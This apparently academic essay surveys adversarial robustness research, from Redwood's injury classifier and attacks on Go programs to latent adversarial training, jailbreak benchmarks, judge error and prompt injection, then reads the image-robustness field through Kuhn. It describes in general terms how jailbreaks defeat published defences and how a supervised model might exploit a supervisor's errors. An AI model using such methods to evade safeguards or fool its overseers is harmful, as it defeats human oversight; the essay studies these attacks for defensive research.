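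In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. They counted any new sentence that introduced an injury to a character as a catastrophe. A second network, a classifier with 304 million weights, scored each proposed sentence, and the system rejected any that scored above a threshold. An adversary could write any story as input.

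Without a norm ball, no program could supply the correct labels, so contractors labelled the examples. They began with 166,210 extracts based on fan fiction. In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote stories containing injuries that the classifier missed, which added 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased such stories, which added 12,514. In the third, contractors used a rewriting tool and added 4,904. The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients and offered replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the classifier's score. Using it was much like running a gradient attack, except that a person chose each step and checked that the character was still hurt.

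Contractors with the tool took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, which was trained on all three rounds. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Their successful attacks also became milder. The worst in a sample of attacks on the original classifier was a joke about a character who has lost a hand. The worst in a sample against the final classifier was a reunion in the afterlife, which only implied that the character's father had died.

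On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of those. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of this reliability to a very strict threshold. The system rejected anything the classifier scored above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences. People who compared filtered and unfiltered stories still found them about equally good.

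The team later decided that its first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher got the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier had also failed to learn from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted stories held back for checking, although most contained injuries. The team suspected that the classifier had mainly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. Gilmer's group had said something similar about defences trained on the attack used to score them.

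The failures were also what Christiano had called benign, meaning that the system was merely incompetent. He cared mostly about malign failures, in which a system uses its abilities to do something harmful. Redwood's small classifier let injuries through because its reading comprehension was poor. A larger model would probably have made fewer such mistakes without anyone learning much about alignment. The team concluded that future experiments should use catastrophes that only a capable model could cause.

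### Rings of stones

Superhuman Go programs have lost to adversarial attacks, and lack of ability is a poor explanation for those losses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, describes a program trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, which it can do because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The attack worked even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

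The adversary plays only legal moves, so there is no image noise or perturbation budget. Go also avoids the labelling problem that had made the norm ball attractive and slowed Redwood's experiment. The rules determine who has won, so a program can search for attacks across all legal play and count its successes without human judges.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, adding positions from the attacks to the program's training games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an adversary retrained against the December 2023 version won 65% of its games when KataGo was making 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 KataGo's main developer added positions from the new attacks to the training games. Another retrained adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move.

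These win rates are lower than those against the undefended program, so the training helped. But the new rings differed from the old ones in ways that hardly affect correct play, and a person can easily deal with all of them. As with the image defences of 2018, resistance to a known attack was weak evidence of resistance to an attack made for the repaired system. The results also weaken the hope that such failures disappear as systems become more capable. But they don't show a system using its abilities to do harm, so they too are evidence about Christiano's benign failures.

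### A norm ball inside the model

Redwood and the Go researchers had to find real inputs that caused a failure. Latent adversarial training avoids this by attacking the model's internal state. Swami Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2018, and Stephen Casper and colleagues applied it to unexpected failures in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Split a network into its early layers $g$, which turn the input into a list of internal values, and its later layers $h$, which turn those values into an answer. The attacker leaves the input $x$ alone and changes the internal values:

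$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(h(g(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

This is Mądry's problem with the norm ball placed around the model's internal values instead of its input. The change is useful for language models partly because words are discrete, whereas internal values are continuous numbers that an attacker can adjust by following a gradient.

Suppose an injury classifier has an internal value that rises to 1 when a story describes a wound. Redwood's contractors had to search for wording that kept this value low. A latent attacker subtracts 0.5 from it directly, and the later layers must learn to recognise the injury from the remaining signs. In principle, this prepares the classifier for many phrasings no contractor has thought of. The method resembles Christiano's pseudo-inputs because the attacker specifies something about the model's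 situation without writing the text that would produce it.

For pictures, researchers justified a small ball by saying that everything in it looks the same to a person. That argument doesn't apply to internal values, because nobody looks at them. The label $y$ is still correct because the input hasn't changed. The limit on $\delta$ is there to stop the attacker from replacing the internal values for a violent story with those for a peaceful one, since the later layers would then have no information that the story was violent.

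The ball keeps the task possible, and researchers hope that small internal changes correspond to meaningful changes in how the model interprets its input, though this is not guaranteed. The ball may contain states that no real input produces, and a real attack may push the model outside it. Facts about human vision don't suggest a value for $\epsilon$, so researchers have to judge it by whether the trained model does better in tests.

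Casper and colleagues ran such tests on image classification, language understanding and text generation. They reported better resistance to new kinds of attack and to trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. As in the RSA-2048 case, the defender can't write the triggering input, so a method that doesn't need it has an advantage. But they also found that a technique meant to make a model more robust sometimes left it more vulnerable to new kinds of failure.

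Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted version the same year. They search for the internal change that makes a language model produce a particular harmful behaviour, then train the model not to produce it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that latent training concentrated a model's representation of refusing harmful requests in fewer internal directions. Attacks computed from other models then worked less well against the trained model, but an attack computed from the trained model itself worked better.

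### Objections to the borrowing

Some people thought safety researchers should not have studied small perturbations. In *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about Gilmer's paper, a reader wondered why so much work had gone into a problem with so little practical use. The suggested answer was that the work was fun and easy, because one short equation defines the problem and nobody needs to know anything about what the pictures show. That may explain why the norm ball became popular, but it doesn't address the argument for worst-case training.

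*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) questions that argument. It holds that safety depends on whether an attack is likely where a model is used, not on whether an attack is possible. On this view, a developer can make a model safe by keeping adversaries away from it, and the model needs to withstand only expected changes to its inputs.

This is a reasonable answer to a human attacker, but it helps much less with Amodei's robot. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, points out that many proposals for aligning AI use one model to train or supervise another. If the supervising model has exploitable errors, the other model may learn to exploit them. The developer can't keep the two apart, because the supervisor has to judge the other model's outputs. FAR.AI also acknowledged that years of robustness research had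 made only modest progress, so developers might need robust supervisors without being able to build them.

Another objection is that the norm ball came with a specification of failure that a computer could check, whereas alignment researchers have nothing comparable for "catastrophe". Some of Christiano's readers thought this ruled out formal verification unless other methods supplied a definition. Christiano hoped that a sufficiently capable overseer could recognise a catastrophic action when shown one. Redwood had chosen injuries because people without special training could recognise them easily. Even so, its labellers judged that only 46% of the first round's training examples contained an injury, although the contractors had been asked to submit only stories that they believed did.

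## What changed when the field turned to language models?

The norm ball had let image researchers avoid the work that Redwood's labellers had to do. Much of the field has since moved to large language models, which write text in reply to a request. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at first treated jailbreaking like the image problem. They wrote programs to search for jailbreaks, hoping to repeat the success of PGD.

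### Nothing for a ball to preserve

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a cat as guacamole achieves nothing by replacing the cat with a bowl of guacamole, because the label is then correct. The norm ball rules out such swaps.

Working instructions for a bomb are an unacceptable answer whatever the user typed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a limit on the input therefore has no purpose here. There is no original answer to preserve, and researchers almost always let the attacker submit anything. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's problem as

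$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}$$

Here $G$ is a harmful goal, $P$ is the attacker's text, and $\mathcal{T}^*$ is the set of all texts of any length, represented as sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). $\mathrm{JUDGE}$ determines whether the model's response serves the goal. By comparison, the image attacker must find a change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ that makes the classifier's output differ from the label $y$. The language model problem has no such limit on the input, and it replaces the label with $\mathrm{JUDGE}$, a function that nobody can write down exactly because "harmful" has no formal definition.

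Some researchers think jailbreaks are easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot never has to explain how to make explosives, whereas a classifier must still answer "guacamole" when shown guacamole. A defender could therefore look for signs of forbidden content inside the model and block it every time. Rando and colleagues doubt this. The same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, so it is hard to define what the model must never say and harder to test that it never says it. They also note that image researchers once hoped to detect adversarial images by similar methods, but newer attacks defeated those detectors.

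### Harder to define, to solve and to evaluate

*Position*, which Rando and colleagues first published in 2025 and revised for a 2026 conference, argues that the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem. Two of its four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking image defences. Everyone agreed on the attacker's goal, the attacker's limits and the score in the image problem, yet it is still largely unsolved after a decade. *Position* warns of another decade without meaningful progress. It compares six areas of research and finds that in five of them nobody has a good way to bound the attack.

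Defining a successful attack is hard even in simple cases. A user who pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful output but gains nothing, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases. The threat model has also expanded to include retraining. Image researchers never let the attacker retrain the classifier, since anyone who can do that can easily ruin its accuracy, but some researchers now want language models that stay safe even after an attacker has retrained them.

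Even "training example" no longer has a clear meaning. Privacy researchers try to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model that can retell the plot of a Harry Potter book may have been trained on the book, or only on reviews and encyclopedia articles about it. Unlearning once meant removing the influence of one example, and exact methods exist for that. It now often means removing all of a model's knowledge of bioweapons while keeping its knowledge of biology.

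The problems are harder to solve because the old search methods work badly on text. PGD can change each pixel value slightly by following the gradient of a loss, but text has no value halfway between two words. There is also no formula for the loss for "harmful", so a program has to optimise a stand-in. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting methods as extremely inefficient and close to random search. Skilled people still find better jailbreaks than programs do. Nasr and colleagues note that this is normal in computer security, where people find most new attacks with the help of tools, and that image classifiers were the exception.

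This hurts defenders too, because adversarial training needs many strong attacks. Defenders of language models have trained them on known jailbreaks, used latent adversarial training, added a separate filter, or randomly altered each request before the model reads it. According to Rando and colleagues, nobody can state precisely how much security any of these approaches provides.

Defences for language models have to be tested for usefulness as well as safety, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. No single test measures how useful a general-purpose model remains after a defence is added. Many leading models also run only on their developers' computers, so a developer can change a model between two experiments without telling anyone, and nobody can then repeat the first experiment.

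Nasr, Tramèr and colleagues broke 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. They judged that the testing of language-model defences against adaptive attacks is now strictly worse than it was in their field a decade ago. New defences are often tested only on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, although image researchers had learned by 2018 that such tests prove little.

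*Position* also gives the case for optimism. Newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but they distinguish the average attack from the worst one, and say that most models still produce harmful text under a good enough attack. Others argue that a company can reduce the risk sufficiently by adding filters and other safeguards around its model. Eykholt's group had made a similar case for monitoring the queries to image classifiers. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't test a complicated system whose workings are secret, so its weaknesses may be discovered only when someone exploits them.

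### From RobustBench to JailbreakBench

In their paper on RobustBench, Croce and colleagues expected its structure to suit other kinds of data, including language, and invited other communities to contribute. Five of the eight people who wrote that paper later helped build JailbreakBench: Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko, Vikash Sehwag, Edoardo Debenedetti and Nicolas Flammarion. Tramèr joined them, as did Eric Wong, who had advised on RobustBench's name. JailbreakBench's leaderboard runs on RobustBench's code. Robey, another JailbreakBench co-author, began his 2024 dissertation with small perturbations of images and ended it with jailbreaks, with JailbreakBench as the last chapter.

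JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each request has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. One harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity that enriches its owner, and its counterpart is for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations to enrich their owners.

| | RobustBench | JailbreakBench |
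|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may submit | A given test picture, with each value changed by at most 8 levels (for CIFAR-10) | Any text of any length |
| What counts as a success | The answer differs from the picture's label | A language model judges the response harmful |
| What the attacker knows | Everything about the network | Varies, and each entry states it |
| Attack used for scoring | AutoAttack, plus any stronger result that others report | None fixed; entrants submit their own jailbreaks |
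| Defences admitted | Only those with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation while classifying | Any |
| Check on usefulness | Clean accuracy | A warning if a defence refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests |
| What entrants must hand over | A public paper and the network's weights | The jailbreak texts, or the code of the defence |

Chao and colleagues accepted nearly every attack and defence because they thought the field was too young for restrictions. They planned to revise the benchmark once the "rules of the game" were better established. They did set some limits, such as allowing attackers to use only text and forbidding them to change the developer's standing instructions to the model.

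This openness makes the scores harder to interpret. Chao and colleagues tested five defences by reusing jailbreaks that had worked on the same models without a defence. They say this may be the simplest kind of evaluation, and warn that an attack designed for the defence might succeed more often. A RobustBench score has the same weakness in principle, but AutoAttack computes new changes for every network it tests.

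The check on usefulness is also lenient, since it triggers a warning only when refusals of harmless requests reach 90%. Of the four models tested, Llama-2 refused more than 60% of these requests without any added defence, while Vicuna refused 9%. Three of the four attacks almost never succeeded against Llama-2, but part of this apparent robustness may have been a general reluctance to answer.

The image leaderboard remains in use. Bunzel still described it in July 2026 as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness.

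### What the automated judge replaces

CIFAR-10 has a fixed label for each test image, and RobustBench automatically compares models' answers with those labels. A jailbroken model writes something new each time, so someone has to read each response. Chao and colleagues gave this job to a second language model. That model replaces both the label and the norm ball, which had kept the label valid.

Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges on 300 responses. Three experts had labelled 200 of these and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The other 100 were responses to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The crudest candidate, which searched for fixed phrases, was right on 56% of the responses, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4 and 90.7% for Llama-3-70B. Chao and colleagues chose Llama because anyone can download its weights, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time.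 The published error rates imply that Llama misclassified 22 of 190 harmless responses as harmful and missed 6 of 110 harmful ones.

Errors of this size matter. If a share $p$ of attacks really succeeds and the judge errs at these rates, the benchmark reports

$$0.945\,p + 0.116\,(1-p)$$

A perfect defence would appear to fail 11.6% of the time, and an attack with a true success rate of 50% would score 53%. That three-point error is as large as a gain that was considered notable on RobustBench. Researchers can't simply subtract the error, because it depends on the kind of response. For example, a flat refusal is easy to recognise, so a defence that always refused would score better than this formula predicts.

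Rando and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that filters responses with a model similar to the judge will also earn a nearly perfect score, because it removes just the responses the judge would have condemned, while harmful responses that both models miss still get through. JailbreakBench forbids entrants to use its own judge for this reason, but a different filter can still miss the same responses. Having people read the responses doesn't fully solve the problem, because few people know enough to say whether a set of instructions for a bomb would work.

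### The standards of late 2026

The industry consortium MLCommons published a more elaborate test in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe how it sends each of eight language models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, first as they stand and then in versions altered by known jailbreak methods. The main measure is the resilience gap, the fall in the share of acceptable responses:

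$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

NVR stands for "non-violating response rate". On average, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so if the overall average weights every model equally, the gap for the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero.

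Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have been robust or failed to understand the altered requests. They may also have learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak, regardless of its content. Redwood's team had suspected much the same of its injury classifier. Errors in judging the responses could also have contributed.

Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates that jailbreak inventors had published, partly because success has no standard definition. Some studies count any response that isn't an outright refusal, some require a serious attempt to answer, and others require the response to achieve the harmful purpose. MLCommons scores each response twice from 0 to 2, once for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and once for how much it helps someone commit it. A response that condemns a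 crime and then explains how to carry it out scores low on the first scale and high on the second. MLCommons then combines the two scores into a verdict, using separate rules for each kind of harm.

Judging the responses is still the weak point. The automated judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe, and their error rate exceeded MLCommons' own target. Maple and colleagues therefore withheld each model's results for each kind of harm.

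Some language-model benchmarks keep their attacks secret. JailbreakBench asks entrants to publish their jailbreaks so that others can repeat the test, but criminals can use published jailbreaks, and developers can train a model on them to raise its score without making it more robust. Image researchers faced only the training problem, because releasing an altered picture of a frog harms nobody. MLCommons lets authorised auditors see the evidence, and everyone else has to trust the auditors.

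The benchmark uses only known, single-message attacks. A small gap is therefore evidence of resistance to those attacks, but by the standard of Nasr and colleagues it is little evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

Government standards have moved on to AI agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf. In November 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft classification of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), with comments due by 18 December. All five of its authors had worked on the previous edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), which dealt mainly with predictive and generative AI, according to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*. NIST (2026) says in its announcement that the new edition concentrates on agents and is meant to establish "a common language". The draft sorts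 attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. These are the parts of a threat model, so the draft should help people state which attacker they have in mind, but it doesn't give them a common problem to solve or a score to compare.

### Does the field want another toy problem?

Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for research on attacks, the security of real systems and scientific understanding, and ask researchers to state in every paper which one it serves. For security, it can be worth showing that a model produces dangerous text even if nobody can define "dangerous" exactly. For science, they recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems, such as the norm ball. Gilmer's group and Olsson had made much the same distinction. Carlini, one of Rando's co-authors, had urged his colleagues towards real systems in 2021. His earlier position is compatible with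 the paper's, though the emphasis has shifted.

*Position* also sets out the opposite view, that the new problems are harder because researchers have finally taken on the real ones. They could have restricted jailbreaks to a fixed number of added words, but have mostly chosen not to. On this view, they had to give up a tidy benchmark to study real attackers.

Rando and colleagues answer that a field unable to make progress on small formal problems has little hope with larger, vaguer ones. Research on the norm ball supports this only in part. Robustness within the ball gave little protection outside it, so success on a small problem does not guarantee success on a large one. But the precise rules made it clear when attackers had broken an image defence, because nobody had to argue about what its designers had claimed.

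Some bounded problems for language models already exist. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence in 2023 against attackers who may add only a limited number of tokens to a harmful request. In its simplest form, it removes tokens from the end one at a time and passes every shortened version to a safety filter. If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of those versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the defence covers about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token additions without trying any of them. Chao and colleagues tested it with a limit of 20 tokens and found it the most solid of the defences they tried. The strongest attack, which had succeeded on about 90% of requests to Vicuna and Llama-2, still succeeded on about a quarter with the defence in place.

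A limit of 20 tokens is harder to justify than the limit of 8 levels was. Image researchers could argue that a larger change might turn the frog into something else. A bomb recipe is no more acceptable after 21 added tokens than after 20, so the token limit would reflect only what researchers can manage.

Problems where success is easy to define and the input has no limit may be more promising. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Rando and colleagues grant that the attacker's aim is often clear here. For example, a program can check whether the agent sent an email it had no permission to send. They still expect a standard toy problem to be hard to set up, because the attacker can write anything and a realistic test needs a realistic working environment. But the researchers who attacked Go programs managed without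 a perturbation budget, because a program could tell who had won.

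## Was this normal science in Kuhn's sense?

Researchers who studied image classifiers agreed on a problem and a score, which jailbreak researchers have yet to do. This agreement is the main reason to compare the image-classifier work with what Kuhn called normal science. No one seems to have made this comparison in print, so it is an interpretation. The nearest precedents are about AI more broadly. The essay *Introduction* considers whether Kuhn's terms help to describe AI as a whole. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, compared paradigms with types of model, such as neural networks and decision trees. They observed that researchers commit to one type because of a few striking successes, then work to improve it and extend it to new problems, much as Kuhn's scientists do with a paradigm.

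Kuhn's account describes the daily work on the norm ball well, especially from 2017 to about 2021, but it is much less useful for explaining why so many people later turned to something else.

| What Kuhn's account leads us to expect | Evidence for | Evidence against | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formulation that the group takes for granted | By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules | A founder and his co-authors questioned the rules in print that year | Good |
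| An exemplar | Mądry's adversarial training supplied puzzles, a method and a standard | It solved its own problem only in part | Good |
| Confidence that a solution exists | People recognise most attacked pictures, and scores kept rising | Some theorems suggested that adversarial examples are unavoidable | Partial |
| A theory to compare with the facts | The min-max formula states the goal exactly | Researchers had no agreed explanation of adversarial examples | Poor |
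| Failures that discredit the researcher | Attackers blamed broken defences on poor testing and kept the norm ball | A few critics blamed the metric | Good |
| Anomalies that precise work exposes | Attacks on better networks produced pictures that no longer matched their labels | Researchers can treat these pictures as faulty test data | Partial |
| A crisis, then a replacement | Many researchers changed subject | They had no crisis beforehand and found no equally precise problem afterwards | Poor |

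### An exemplar without a theory

Mądry's 2017 paper did what an exemplar should do by giving other groups problems to work on. Its networks lost accuracy on unaltered pictures, and Zhang's group turned that loss into a puzzle. Its training was slow, and other groups competed to speed it up. Most of them kept its method of training on attacked pictures and compared their scores with those in the paper. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network classified fewer than half of the attacked pictures correctly. That is a modest result for an exemplar, but Franklin's theory of electricity also left gaps for others to work on.

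It is harder to find a theory that these researchers shared. In Kuhn's example, someone who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light must use optical theory to show that the numbers it attaches to spectral lines are wavelengths. Otherwise, colleagues may conclude that the builder has measured nothing. AutoAttack meets part of this demand, because the quantity it estimates has an exact definition. But no accepted theory predicted how robust a given network should be. Until Bartoldson's group fitted scaling laws in 2024, researchers could see that a score of 60% was better than 55%, but they had no prediction to compare either score with.

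*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, reported that researchers had no unanimously accepted explanation for adversarial examples and used several definitions of robustness. It also raised the question of when the problem would count as solved. Seven years later, Gorton and Lewis were still proposing a new explanation.

Kuhn answers this objection well in his postscript. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century worked with constant proportions and combining weights, tools they owed to John Dalton's atomic theory, but they disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Kuhn concluded that how much a community must agree on depends on what it does. Dotan and Milli similarly noticed that types of model can organise research without being theories, and wondered how central theory is to the idea of a paradigm.

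The chemists, though, used laws about how substances combine, which a new compound could have contradicted. The norm ball is a decision about what to measure, so no experiment can refute it. Researchers shared some findings about networks, such as that attacks carry over between them, but most of their puzzles came from the score.

### Blaming the carpenter

Kuhn quotes the proverb "It is a poor carpenter who blames his tools" to explain why a failed solution discredits the scientist and not the theory. The broken defences of 2017 to 2022 fit this description, since the attackers faulted the designers' testing and kept using the norm ball. Carlini and colleagues quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you must not fool yourself" in their testing guidelines, which puts the responsibility on the tester.

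Gilmer and colleagues blamed the repeated refutations on the main measure of progress. They argued that refutations are likely when that measure is an NP-hard problem, and they saw no simple way to fix this. Goodfellow co-authored this critique only four years after his own paper, which is awkward for the Kuhnian reading because people doing normal science are supposed to have stopped debating foundations.

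But Gilmer's group mainly disputed the claim that this work makes systems secure, and normal science doesn't need a practical purpose. Kuhn says that the answer to a good puzzle need not be interesting or important in itself. He thought people keep working because they believe that, with enough skill, they can solve something nobody has solved before, or solved so well. A researcher could therefore accept everything the group wrote about stop signs and cheques and still try to raise robust accuracy, as long as the resulting paper didn't call this security.

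Many did continue, often without giving up the security claim. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) answers objections to research on the norm ball, including the objection that more data and larger models will remove the problem anyway. It treats the security concern as uncontroversial, but also argues that a network with adversarial examples cannot be conceptually sound, which is a reason for the research that doesn't depend on attackers. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, was more critical. In a talk abstract, he called the field "new and immature" and said that its prevailing definitions of adversarial examples were unlikely to be the right ones. Such disputes are typical of Kuhn's pre-paradigm schools, but most papers on defences did not address them.

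Kuhn warned that a paradigm can "insulate the community" from socially important problems that it cannot turn into puzzles, and this one did. A pirated broadcast or a phishing page has no norm ball in which every variation can inherit its label, so a program can't generate and score variations without people to check the results. Papers on defences could mention such cases in their introductions, but they seldom tested them. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had both used the standard rules to secure a real system and analysed the threats to it. Security researchers elsewhere continued to work on spam and malware, which fits Kuhn's observation that a community may dismiss a problem as the concern of another discipline. He also thought that such problems can be a distraction and that ignoring them helps a science advance quickly. Robust accuracy did improve, but many of the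 researchers improving it said that they were working on the problems their method left out.

### Did the puzzle have a solution?

Kuhn doesn't count a jigsaw with pieces from two different boxes as a puzzle, because it may be impossible to complete. By 2018 so many defences had failed that some researchers wondered whether the norm-ball problem might also be impossible to solve. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved that for some kinds of data no classifier can avoid adversarial examples.

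Their argument is geometric. If you paint the northern half of a globe and then extend the paint south by a tenth of the globe's radius, it covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 picture, the same extension leaves out fewer than one point in seven million. No region that fills half of the sphere grows more slowly than a hemisphere. If a classifier answers "frog" on no more than half of the sphere, the region where it gives other answers fills at least half. Nearly every point on the sphere, including nearly every point it calls a frog, is therefore a short distance from a point where it gives another answer.

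Pictures with values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, not on a sphere, but a similar result holds there. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, and draw a random picture from that class. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an attacker can change the answer with a change of L2 length at most $\epsilon$, is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

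Here $U$ is the maximum of the class's probability density. If the pictures of a class fill half the cube evenly, $U$ is 2, and a budget of 1 is enough to fool the classifier on at least 98.6% of them. The longest possible change, between opposite corners of the cube, is about 55 long.

Real photographs fill far less than half the cube. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the photographs of a class occupy a tiny part of the cube, $U$ is enormous, and the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues knew this, and also showed that the number of pixels is not the cause by itself. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a square of four identical pixels exactly doubles both the length of the change needed to fool every possible classifier and the L2 length of the picture. The enlarged digits have about as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures,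 but CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, which they attributed to the greater complexity of photographs.

The theorem is also weak for the L-infinity norm, which most of the leaderboard research used. With a budget of 8/255, it guarantees nothing even for a class spread evenly over half of the cube. Shafahi's group concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures the change.

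Other researchers then asked whether real data meet the theorem's conditions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reported that this geometric effect was not the only reason existing classifiers were vulnerable, and that the impossibility results "should not cause us to lose hope". Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of values grows. Concentration is not enough, since two classes might occupy the same small region. If the regions are also more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a classifier can give each region and everything within $\epsilon$ of it a single label, so no permitted change to an input from one of the regions will change its label. The 2023 result does not contradict the earlier theorem, which is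 informative only for classes that are spread out, and it does not provide a way to find the regions.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the conditions on three collections of pictures. (They also corrected a misprint in the 2018 theorem, and the formula above is their version.) They estimated the volume of a box holding all the pictures in a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the box for a typical class takes up about $10^{-1067}$ of the cube's volume. At the correspondingly high density, the theorem guarantees nothing until the attacker's change has an L2 length of about 28, which is 56 times the leaderboard's budget. The estimate is rough because they had only 300 photographs per class and made the rest by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering those.

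The impossibility theorem thus does not apply to real data, but larger images were still easier to attack. For one network, the average squared change per value needed for a 90% attack success rate fell tenfold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels on each side. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

So nobody had proved whether or not a solution existed. Kuhn requires only that a community can assume its problems have solutions while it takes the paradigm for granted. Image researchers had some reason to assume this because of human vision, which Pal and colleagues cite as an example of a fairly robust classifier. Most researchers were also trying to beat the previous best score, which was an easier puzzle than the one in the theorems, and for years each new record showed that this was possible.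 Shafahi's group had asked whether the whole puzzle could ever be solved, which people doing normal science seldom ask.

### Are the invalid pictures an anomaly?

Bartoldson's group judged that attacks within the usual budget had made 727 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures invalid, because the pictures no longer clearly matched their labels. Limiting changes to a small ball was supposed to prevent this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the term "proximity assumption" for the expectation that the correct label almost always stays the same after a small change.

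The proximity assumption matters because two definitions of a successful attack agree as long as it holds. Under the first, an attack succeeds if the classifier's output differs from the correct label of the original picture. Under the second, the output must differ from the correct label of the altered picture. If an attack turns a frog into something that people would call a cat, and the classifier outputs "cat", the attack succeeds only under the first definition, which is the one RobustBench uses.

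Kuhn tells a similar story about oxygen. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested their new gas with a standard procedure for measuring the goodness of air. They mixed it with a fixed proportion of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured how much gas was left. The result was close to that for ordinary air, so they identified the gas as air. Past experience had made the procedure seem reliable, but using it meant assuming that no gas could behave as oxygen does. Priestley found the difference much later, when he tried other proportions. AutoAttack compares every answer with the original label, so it can't detect when a label is no longer correct. Bartoldson's group discovered the problem by showing the pictures to people.

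Precise work also helped expose the anomaly, as Kuhn's account predicts. Kuhn argued that people notice an anomaly only if they know exactly what to expect, which is how narrow research can undermine its own assumptions. Invalid pictures probably became common enough to matter only after defences had improved for years, because robust networks are harder to fool without changing what a picture shows. The 727 pictures amount to 7.3 percentage points of robust accuracy, more than twice the gain that set the last record.

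One can object that these pictures are easy to accommodate within the framework, since researchers could remove them from the test or choose a smaller budget. Kuhn would not regard this as decisive, because he saw no sharp line between a puzzle and a counterexample. In his account, Copernicus saw counterexamples where most of Ptolemy's other successors had seen puzzles. Kuhn also counted X-rays as an anomaly, although no accepted theory had ruled them out, because they violated expectations about familiar equipment and meant that some completed work had to be redone.

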